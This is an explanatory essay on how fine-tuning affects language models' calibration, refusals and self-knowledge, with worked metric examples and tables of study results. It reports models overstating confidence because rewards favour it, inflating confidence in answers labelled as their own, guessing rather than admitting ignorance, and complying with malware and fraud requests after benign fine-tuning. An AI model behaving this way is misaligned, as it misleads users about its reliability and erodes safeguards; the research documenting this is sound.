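# Fine-Tuning Damage to Calibration and Safety Training as Evidence About AI Self-Knowledge

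## Self-knowledge, calibration and what a precedent would have to show

In research on large language models, self-knowledge is a model's ability to make accurate statements about its own knowledge, behavior or internal states. A model has some self-knowledge if 60% of the answers it marks as 60% certain are right, or if it correctly predicts that it would abandon a correct answer when challenged. This ability would be useful to developers, who can test only a fraction of the situations a model will meet and would like to ask it about the rest. A self-report is any statement a model makes about itself, accurate or not.

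When developers keep training a model after its first release, the further training can make it overconfident, weaken its refusals of dangerous requests and erase earlier skills. There is much less evidence about the effect on self-knowledge. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of how far models can monitor and regulate their own processing, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call the effect of later training on these abilities "not yet well-established". They cite one direct comparison, by Cacioli, of Meta's Llama 3 before and after instruction training. After the training, the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well relative to its skill at the task, and the loss was larger in science than in art or history. The case for expecting damage to self-knowledge therefore rests largely on analogy with the better-studied losses.

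### How developers train a model, and train it again

A language model starts as a network with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, developers feed the network up to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a base model is generally not yet suited to practical use, and that developers adapt it with more training. Fine-tuning is the general term for this further training on a narrower set of data or rewards.

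Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference training uses judgments about which of two answers is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict those judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward for the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the second model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the comparisons. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers can replace human judgments with a reward from the program, such as +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one.

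All of these methods can change every weight in the network, which takes a lot of computation. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce this burden. The developer freezes an original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the network computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-8 adapter holds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

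Continual learning means repeating such training on new data or tasks after a model's first release. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) says providers usually update models centrally every few weeks or months. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes modern models as largely static once deployed. Some products are updated much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the coding company Cursor turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards, updates the weights and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

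The classic danger of repeated training is catastrophic forgetting. *MSSR* (2026), a paper on replaying old training examples, defines this as a decline in performance on earlier tasks while the model acquires new knowledge. Cursor runs a set of evaluations on each new model version before release to catch such declines. These evaluations can detect only declines in what they measure, and self-knowledge requires several different measurements.

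### Four kinds of self-knowledge

A model's self-knowledge may include knowing which questions it can answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured this in two ways. For P(True), the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. For P(IK), short for "I know", the researchers trained the model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They scored the prediction against the share of correct answers among many samples, so a model that gets a question right in 12 of 30 attempts has a true P(IK) of 0.4. Because the model might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone, they also compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was better at predicting its own successes than the other's, though the effects were small.

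Self-prediction in its narrowest form, knowing what one would do on a particular prompt, is a separate ability. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a model a prompt inside a hypothetical question and asked about some property of the answer it would produce, such as its second character or whether it would favor the more wealth-seeking option. They then ran the same prompt in a separate conversation and compared the actual answer with the prediction. Before training on this task, models did about as well as a guesser who always names the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

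Models' tendencies across situations are harder for them to report. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested twelve models on nine behavioral evaluations. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pushback in each academic subject. The model was also asked to predict these rates, and its predictions were correlated with the measured rates, with 1 meaning the patterns matched perfectly and 0 meaning they were unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.04 when the model saw only a description of the situation and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. But it was 0.28 when the model was asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The models seemed to be describing AI assistants as a type rather than themselves.

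Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for the contrast with single prompts. A network computes its response to one prompt in one run, so training can attach a report to that computation, but no single run computes a rate over hundreds of situations. Their explanation is conjecture, and models can report some of their tendencies. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could state that the code it writes is insecure, although no training example included that statement. Naming one conspicuous habit is probably easier than ranking dozens of situations by how often the habit appears.

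The last kind concerns activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while it processes text. Nobody can check a report about activations by watching behavior, so Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted known content into them. He recorded the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", added it to the activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings and never reported an injection in trials without one.

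Lindsey used injection because an accurate self-report alone proves little. A model can correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training included that sentence. He therefore requires grounding, meaning that the report would have been different if the internal state had been different. Introspection is self-knowledge that rests on a model's access to its own states or dispositions, which an equally informed outsider would lack. Binder and colleagues tested for it by training a second model on the first one's recorded behavior and comparing how well each predicted the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. Such comparisons remain open to dispute, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that behavioral accuracy often can't show whether a model introspects without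 evidence about mechanism. It cites work on judgments about language in which a model's apparent advantage in reporting on itself came mostly from similarity between models. Self-knowledge is broader than introspection, so a model can lose it whether or not it could ever introspect.

### Calibration and discrimination

Most of the evidence on damage from fine-tuning concerns the first kind of self-knowledge, and researchers usually measure it through confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard definition: a model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into a number. The researcher sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages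 the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. All the answers fall into one confidence group, with a gap of |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Each of the 70 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. The model would have scored the same by putting 50% on every answer.

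Discrimination means having higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones, and neither number isolates it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. The AUC is the share of these bets won, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The four invented models below each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly.

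| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| C | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| D | 100% and 60% on the same two groups as C | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

Model B has a perfect ECE, but its confidences don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUC alongside the other two measures because this can happen. Model D is overconfident but ranks its answers as well as C does. Subtracting ten points from each of D's confidences corrects them completely, but no adjustment of that sort can fix B's ranking. A study that reports only a worse ECE after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show whether the model's confidences have shifted, as in D, or no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, as in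 B.

The source of the confidence figure also matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities the network assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so training may damage the stated confidence but leave the token probabilities intact. ECE also has a technical weakness, since its value depends on how the researcher draws the groups.

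### The argument from precedent

The inference from known damage to expected damage has three steps:

1. Further training has damaged models' calibration and their trained refusals.
2. Self-knowledge resembles calibration and refusal in the respects that made them vulnerable.
3. Further training, continual learning included, will therefore probably damage self-knowledge too.

Nearly all the doubt is about whether self-knowledge resembles calibration and safety training closely enough. It might not, because fine-tuning may have damaged those two for a reason that doesn't apply to self-knowledge, or because self-knowledge may sit at a different depth in the network or have a different kind of target.

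How far the precedent extends to self-knowledge depends first on what caused the damage. Some damage comes from objective pressure, meaning that the training reward itself favors it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues' argument that most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model trained for such scores should become a confident guesser. Other damage is incidental forgetting, in which an ability that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes erodes as the weights change for other reasons. If rewards caused the overconfidence, the precedent applies only to self-reports that some reward pushes away from the truth. Blandfort and Pawar observe that nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards a model for tracking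 its own tendencies. Self-knowledge is therefore unprotected, but that is less worrying than a reward that works against it.

Depth can mean how far into an answer the effects of safety training reach, or position among the network's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Alignment is shallow in the first sense when safety training changes mainly the first few words of a model's answers, and a refusal that depends on its opening words is easy to undo. Lindsey's experiments concern the second sense, and detection peaked when he injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through the layers. A report that draws on processing that deep in the network might survive training that rewrites the openings of answers, but it might also break more easily, since more parts have to keep working together. Lindsey warns that the mechanisms could be "rather shallow and narrowly specialized",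 so the location of the peak does not show whether the ability is robust.

### Fixed and model-dependent targets

Even if cause and depth matched, the targets would still differ. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent has a fixed target, because refusal is the correct response however the model changes. The correct self-report depends on the model as well as the question, so it can change when the model does.

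Suppose a model gives up correct answers under pushback 40% of the time, and its self-report gives that figure. If further training lowers the rate to 10% but leaves the self-report unchanged, the report is now 30 points too high, even though the model has forgotten nothing. Unlike a preserved refusal, which is still correct, a preserved self-report becomes false once the behavior it describes changes. Preventing forgetting would therefore be enough for refusals but could be exactly the wrong aim for self-reports.

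Changes of this sort happen in products. At one stage in Cursor's training, Composer drifted toward asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling edit rate and changed the reward. During the drift, the true answer to "how often do you edit without asking first?" changed between versions a few hours apart. Training a model to describe itself can also change its behavior. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior, the models got better at the self-predictions they had practiced, but the training also altered how they behaved, so their self-descriptions partly fit the models as they had been before tuning.

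Calibration falls between refusal and self-report. Confidence should always match accuracy, but the right confidence for a given question changes with what the model knows. Confidence of 40% may be right for a model that half remembers a fact, but far too low once it has learned the fact properly. Evidence about calibration is therefore a closer precedent than evidence about refusals, provided the researchers tested whether confidence changed with knowledge.

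The same point applies to before-and-after tests. To test refusals, a researcher can repeat the old prompts and count how many the model refuses. To test self-reports, the researcher has to measure the model's behavior again after the training, and should score the new reports against both the old and new behavior. In the pushback example, a report of 10% matches the new behavior and a report of 40% matches the old. A report of 75% matches neither, and a pattern of such answers across many situations would suggest that the model has lost the ability to report its own behavior accurately.

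## Reward training makes models overconfident

Calibration is the closest precedent. Researchers broadly agree that models are more overconfident after post-training, but they disagree about which stage of it is responsible, and so about whether pressure from the training objective caused the damage.

### Early results from 2022 and 2023

The first measurements come from models now several generations old. Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options under letters, the probabilities the largest model gave to answers came close to how often those answers were right. Calibration improved with model size, but it also depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made it much worse.

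The researchers also looked briefly at a model that had gone through RLHF. Its probabilities were far too extreme, but the researchers could largely correct them by adjusting a single number, the temperature T. The model gives each option a score, divides the scores by T and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose it gives one of two options a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Raising T from 1 to 2.5 changes the odds to 19^(1/2.5), or about 3.2 to 1, which lowers the probability to 76%.

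The same temperature of 2.5 worked for three different evaluations. Adjusting the temperature never changes which option the model ranks first, so it can produce well-spread, calibrated confidences only if the model still gives higher probabilities to the answers it is more likely to get right. RLHF had apparently made this model's confidences too extreme but kept their order, as with the hypothetical model D in the previous section. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that no temperature adjustment can fix.

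OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison, which plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after the later training. Average scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%, so the shift in confidence did not come from a change in what the model knew.

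Developers rarely publish such comparisons now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from small open models.

### Why a reward for correct answers drives probabilities to 1

Pretraining favors accurate probabilities. For each token, the training penalty is −ln(q), where q is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. Suppose a text continues with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the network gives "yes" a probability of 60%. At 99%, the average penalty is 1.85.

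A reward for correctness works differently, because it depends only on the answer the model gives:

average reward = sum over answers of (probability of giving the answer) × (probability that it is right)

Imagine many questions that the model cannot tell apart, each with three candidate answers that have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being right. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a model that gives the answers in those proportions averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, while one that always gives the first answer averages 0.60. Moving probability to the first answer always raises the average reward, so training pushes that answer's probability up to 1.0, even though it is right only 60% of the time.

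Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give a general version of this argument. They prove that a correctness reward, without an extra term that favors variety, is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response. Their claim that every optimum has this form is too strong, since a model that splits its probability between two correct responses gets the same reward. Their proof also assumes that each training question has a settled right answer, and a model that always gives that answer is justified in being certain. The overconfidence appears on new questions, where the model's probabilities are just as extreme but its answers are more often wrong.

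An output probability is the chance that the model will give a certain answer. Pretraining makes it also an estimate of whether the answer is correct, but a correctness reward removes the reason for the two to agree. A person who is 60% sure of an answer would still give it every time, so in a sense the trained model makes no mistake by doing the same. Its output probabilities become a worse guide to accuracy, but the model may still have the information about how likely it is to be right.

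Some of that information disappears from the output once the probabilities reach 1.0. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, while the larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Temperature scaling cannot separate these tied answers. An analyst can still assign the whole group its average accuracy, and with a correction fitted to past answers, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 0.048 on every benchmark in the study. But the corrected confidence cannot show which of the tied answers are wrong. There is no matching result for the pretrained versions of these models, so the study does not establish how many of the ties came from reward training.

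### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Training on mathematics and code is the cleanest test because a program, rather than human raters, gives the reward. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions and a program scored them. GRPO then made the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was giving nearly the same confidence to every answer.

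In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on the older Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and asked it to state its confidence as a number. They also tested it on six datasets it had not trained on. The table gives the results of ordinary correctness training in both studies, with the figure from before training listed first.

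| Study and test | Kind of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, five math benchmarks | token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues, five math benchmarks | stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other datasets | stated | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |

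ECE improved on the kinds of task the models had trained on because accuracy rose faster than confidence. A model that is always 98% confident is still overconfident when it is right 60% of the time, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy is smaller than when it is right 49% of the time. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE got worse. Damani and colleagues found the same pattern after training on mathematics, with ECE falling from 0.39 to 0.26 on math and rising from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere.

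Ma and colleagues therefore also report a measure that covers only the confidence groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across the five math benchmarks. Under their printed formula, this measure cannot be larger than ECE, but the reported one is, so they probably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. If so, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in the overconfident groups, even though the model's overall calibration improved.

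The drops in the AUC column are more worrying for self-knowledge, because rescaling cannot restore lost discrimination. But the loss is not general, since training raised the AUC of the token probabilities on all three coding benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used (from 0.634 to 0.693, 0.659 to 0.788, and 0.802 to 0.821).

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to correctness before training, so training had little to damage. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, its AUC was 0.54 before training, barely better than chance, and 0.50 afterward. In the same trained model, the probabilities of the answer tokens had an AUC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. The network still contained information about which of its answers were right, but its stated confidence did not reflect it. A study that measured only stated confidence would have concluded that the model had no such information.

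### Stated confidence and the taste of reward models

Preference training offers a more direct explanation of why models state too much confidence than a correctness reward does, because a correctness reward never scores a phrase such as "I am 90% sure". *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two open models before and after preference training, one with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Each model answered common-sense questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference training and bunched near the top of the scale afterwards.

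To find the cause, the researchers tested the reward models, which stand in for human judges in RLHF. They made two versions of existing answers, one with an invented confidence score from 7 to 10 and one with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad. A language model trained on such rewards can therefore earn more by stating higher confidence, without being right more often. The bias was probably an accident, since the data used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores. It still counts as objective pressure because overstating confidence raises the reward.

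The effect on calibration was less consistent than the effect on the ratings. Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B in nine of twelve comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. With Mistral 7B answering directly, ECE rose in five of six comparisons, but by less than 0.02 each time. Both models were already badly overconfident before PPO. For example, when Llama 3 8B answered grade-school math problems without reasoning, it got only 12% right and had an ECE of 0.86.

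Leng and colleagues also changed the reward. In one version, stating high confidence raised the reward if the answer scored above a running average and lowered it if it scored below. On the common-sense questions, this cut Llama 3 8B's ECE from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046, without loss of accuracy. The model's average confidence was now about right, but the AUC stayed at 0.58, so its confidence was hardly more useful for telling wrong answers from right ones.

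Stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities in some models and worse in others. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature correction. Ma and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen3-8B, both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Higher confidence in answers labeled as the model's own

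A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the pretrained and chat versions of six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On MMLU, the token probabilities of every chat version were worse calibrated than those of its pretrained counterpart. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose least in Llama 3.1 70B, from 0.057 to 0.109, and most in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.062 to 0.421.

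Chat models read conversations in a format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The researchers first ran the chat versions without this format to check whether it had caused the rise in ECE. On average, ECE rose by 15.8 points, of which the further training accounted for 13.1 and the format for 2.7.

They then used the format to test for what they call ownership bias. They showed chat models a question and one of its four possible answers, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, the models' confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers asked. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, of 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising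 confidence in the user's answers.

When the researchers placed each of the four answers to a question in the assistant's turn, one at a time, the model's confidences in them added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. They should add up to 100%, because only one of the four can be right. Labeling an answer as the assistant's was enough to raise the model's confidence in it, even though the model would never have chosen many of these answers.

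Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly assume they must have been confident in any answer they gave. That would be a reasonable inference about oneself, but here it rests on a false premise. A self-report based on this rule is not introspection in the sense used here, because any reader of the transcript could apply the same rule. The experiment does not show that reward training created the bias, since the finished chat versions had gone through several kinds of training. An easy remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking about it.

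### Results that point away from the reward

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration after each stage of training and found that it worsened before any reward training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on instructions with example answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose, and it generally rose further with each pass through the data. Calibration was worst after training on Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 seed tasks. A more varied dataset written by volunteers did less harm. When the researchers then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model, calibration did not get noticeably worse.

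However, the experiment was a fairly weak test of RLHF. The researchers used low-rank adapters for the RLHF stage, and their results show that adapters protect calibration. During instruction tuning, the damage with adapters was often only around 0.001. Another language model, rather than people, ranked the answers used to train the reward model. The model being tested was also already miscalibrated when RLHF began, so there may have been less calibration left to damage. The result does show that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration without any reward.

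*Know When You're Wrong* (2026), by contrast, argues that supervised fine-tuning produces calibrated confidence because it uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, whereas PPO, GRPO and DPO cause overconfidence because the model exploits the reward. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) likewise shows that a Llama 3.1 model was markedly overconfident after DPO, and that further fine-tuning could repair the overconfidence.

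The two positions can be reconciled. The supervised penalty makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If the text shows how often answers of a certain kind are right, the model becomes calibrated. But if the text consists of another model's fluent, similarly phrased answers, and the model trains on the same examples several times, it learns to reproduce those answers with near certainty, whether or not it would get such questions right. This explanation fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that the more uniform dataset did more harm, though they did not test it directly. If it is correct, supervised training can cause overconfidence as well as reward training.

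A third result gives reason to doubt that the training damages self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, compared the confidence that Llama 3.1 8B stated with its uncertainty when it only answered the question in a separate run. The two agreed better than chance in the pretrained model, more closely after instruction tuning, and more closely still after fine-tuning with adapters.

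The same study trained the model on a game in which it could answer a question or delegate it to someone else. The training examples contained only these choices, but the model's stated confidence afterwards matched its uncertainty better. The researchers also found directions in the model's activations that corresponded to confidence. Changing the activations along these directions changed the model's stated confidence but left its accuracy mostly intact, which is evidence that its confidence reports depend on an internal signal.

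This finding is compatible with growing overconfidence because it compares stated confidence with the model's output probabilities, not with its accuracy. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its answers, reports 95% confidence, and is right 60% of the time. Its stated confidence matches its output probabilities but is 35 points higher than its accuracy. If reward training inflates the probabilities while instruction tuning ties stated confidence more closely to them, the model's self-reports could reflect its internal state more accurately while becoming worse predictors of whether its answers are right. Evidence of overconfidence therefore does not necessarily show that self-reports have stopped tracking the internal states they describe.

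### A reward for honest confidence

If a reward causes the overconfidence, a different reward should be able to prevent it. Damani and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the average reward is

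p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)²

The last term penalizes any difference between the stated confidence q and the true chance p, and it is zero only when q = p. At p = 0.6, a model that states 1.0 earns an average of 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, while one that states 0.6 earns an average of 0.36. Calculating the reward doesn't require knowing p, only whether each answer is right.

The formula also keeps the model from giving bad answers on purpose. With honest confidence, the average reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, an honest model at p = 0.6 would average −0.24, while one that gave an absurd answer and stated 0% confidence would get 0, the maximum. Even with the correctness term, the absurd answer would get a higher reward if the logarithmic penalty from pretraining replaced the Brier penalty, because the honest model would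 average 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it can never exceed 1.

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the changed reward greatly improved calibration. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On mathematics, ECE was 0.26 after ordinary training and 0.10 after RLCR. Across the six datasets on which the HotpotQA models had not trained, ordinary training raised ECE from 0.40 to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21. That is still a large average gap between confidence and accuracy, so the improvement in calibration only partly carried over to new kinds of question.

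AUC also improved, from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and from 0.50 to 0.68 on the other datasets, so RLCR did more than lower every confidence by the same amount. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip that reasoning, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

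The researchers suggest that the confidence may generalize because the correct value changes during training. As the model gets better at the task, its probability of success, p, rises, and a confidence that was accurate earlier becomes too low. The model has to keep adjusting its confidence to match its current ability, as it would under continual learning to keep its self-reports accurate. This is one of several hypotheses the researchers offer, and they did not isolate its effect.

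It is also unclear whether the improved confidence is introspective. The researchers trained a separate copy of the original Qwen model to judge the ordinary model's answers. On mathematics, this judge had an AUC of 0.78, while the RLCR model had 0.67 when judging its own answers, although RLCR matched the judge after a short stage of supervised training. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model did slightly better than the judge, with 0.69 against 0.66. The comparison gives little sign that the RLCR model needed privileged access to itself, although the judge was not a complete outsider because it started from the same pretrained weights.

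Researchers disagree about how much RLCR reduces accuracy. When Ma and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% after ordinary training with stated confidence. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gap is about two problems. Average accuracy across all five math benchmarks was 56.5% with RLCR and 57.4% with ordinary training. The drop was clearer on one coding benchmark, from 32.0% to 26.7%.

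Ma and colleagues attribute this tradeoff to a conflict between two adjustments to the same weights. If a model is overconfident and its more confident solutions are more often right, an update that favors right solutions also raises its average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it. This is consistent with the derivation above, which shows where the reward is highest, not how easily training gets there. To avoid the conflict, they have the model state its confidence after the solution and reward each part separately. The correctness reward adjusts only the solution tokens, and the calibration reward adjusts only the confidence tokens. With this separation, the model reached 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 across the math benchmarks, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 without it.

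## Ordinary fine-tuning weakens trained refusals

The overconfidence described in the previous section may come from rewards that favor it, but models can lose their refusals after fine-tuning on harmless examples unrelated to refusing. Chat models learn to decline dangerous requests during safety training. When companies then adapt these models to tasks such as summarizing conversations or writing database queries, the adapted versions often comply with requests that the originals refused.

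### The 2023 result

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started this line of research with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass through popular instruction datasets: Alpaca, Dolly and, for Llama only, LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

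| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The models still refused most of the requests, but refusals about malware and fraud were consistently among the weakest. The damage generally grew when the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, or computed each update from fewer examples.

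Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The models might have forgotten their safety training while learning something else (incidental forgetting). Or helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict, so that training only on helpful answers pushes a model toward answering everything. That would be closer to objective pressure, even though no training example involved a dangerous request. The 2023 experiments could not distinguish between these causes.

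### Replications and noisy measurements

Later experiments found the same effect in newer models, sometimes after very little training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open models with five passes over 100 Alpaca examples. On the same 330 requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. Extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals lowered the starting rates to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised them to 59.6% and 67.5%, respectively.

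The Llama result partly reflects rough training that damaged much more than the model's refusals. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The Qwen model is better evidence of selective damage, because its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after the 100 examples.

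*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such results vary. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with low-rank adapters on Alpaca and Dolly, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the models on the 440 unsafe requests of SORRY-Bench. Average harmfulness rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. But in the most extreme case, two runs that differed only in their random seed had harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, though its links lead to the pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, part of the increase may reflect better instruction following, because a pretrained model has few refusals for fine-tuning to weaken.

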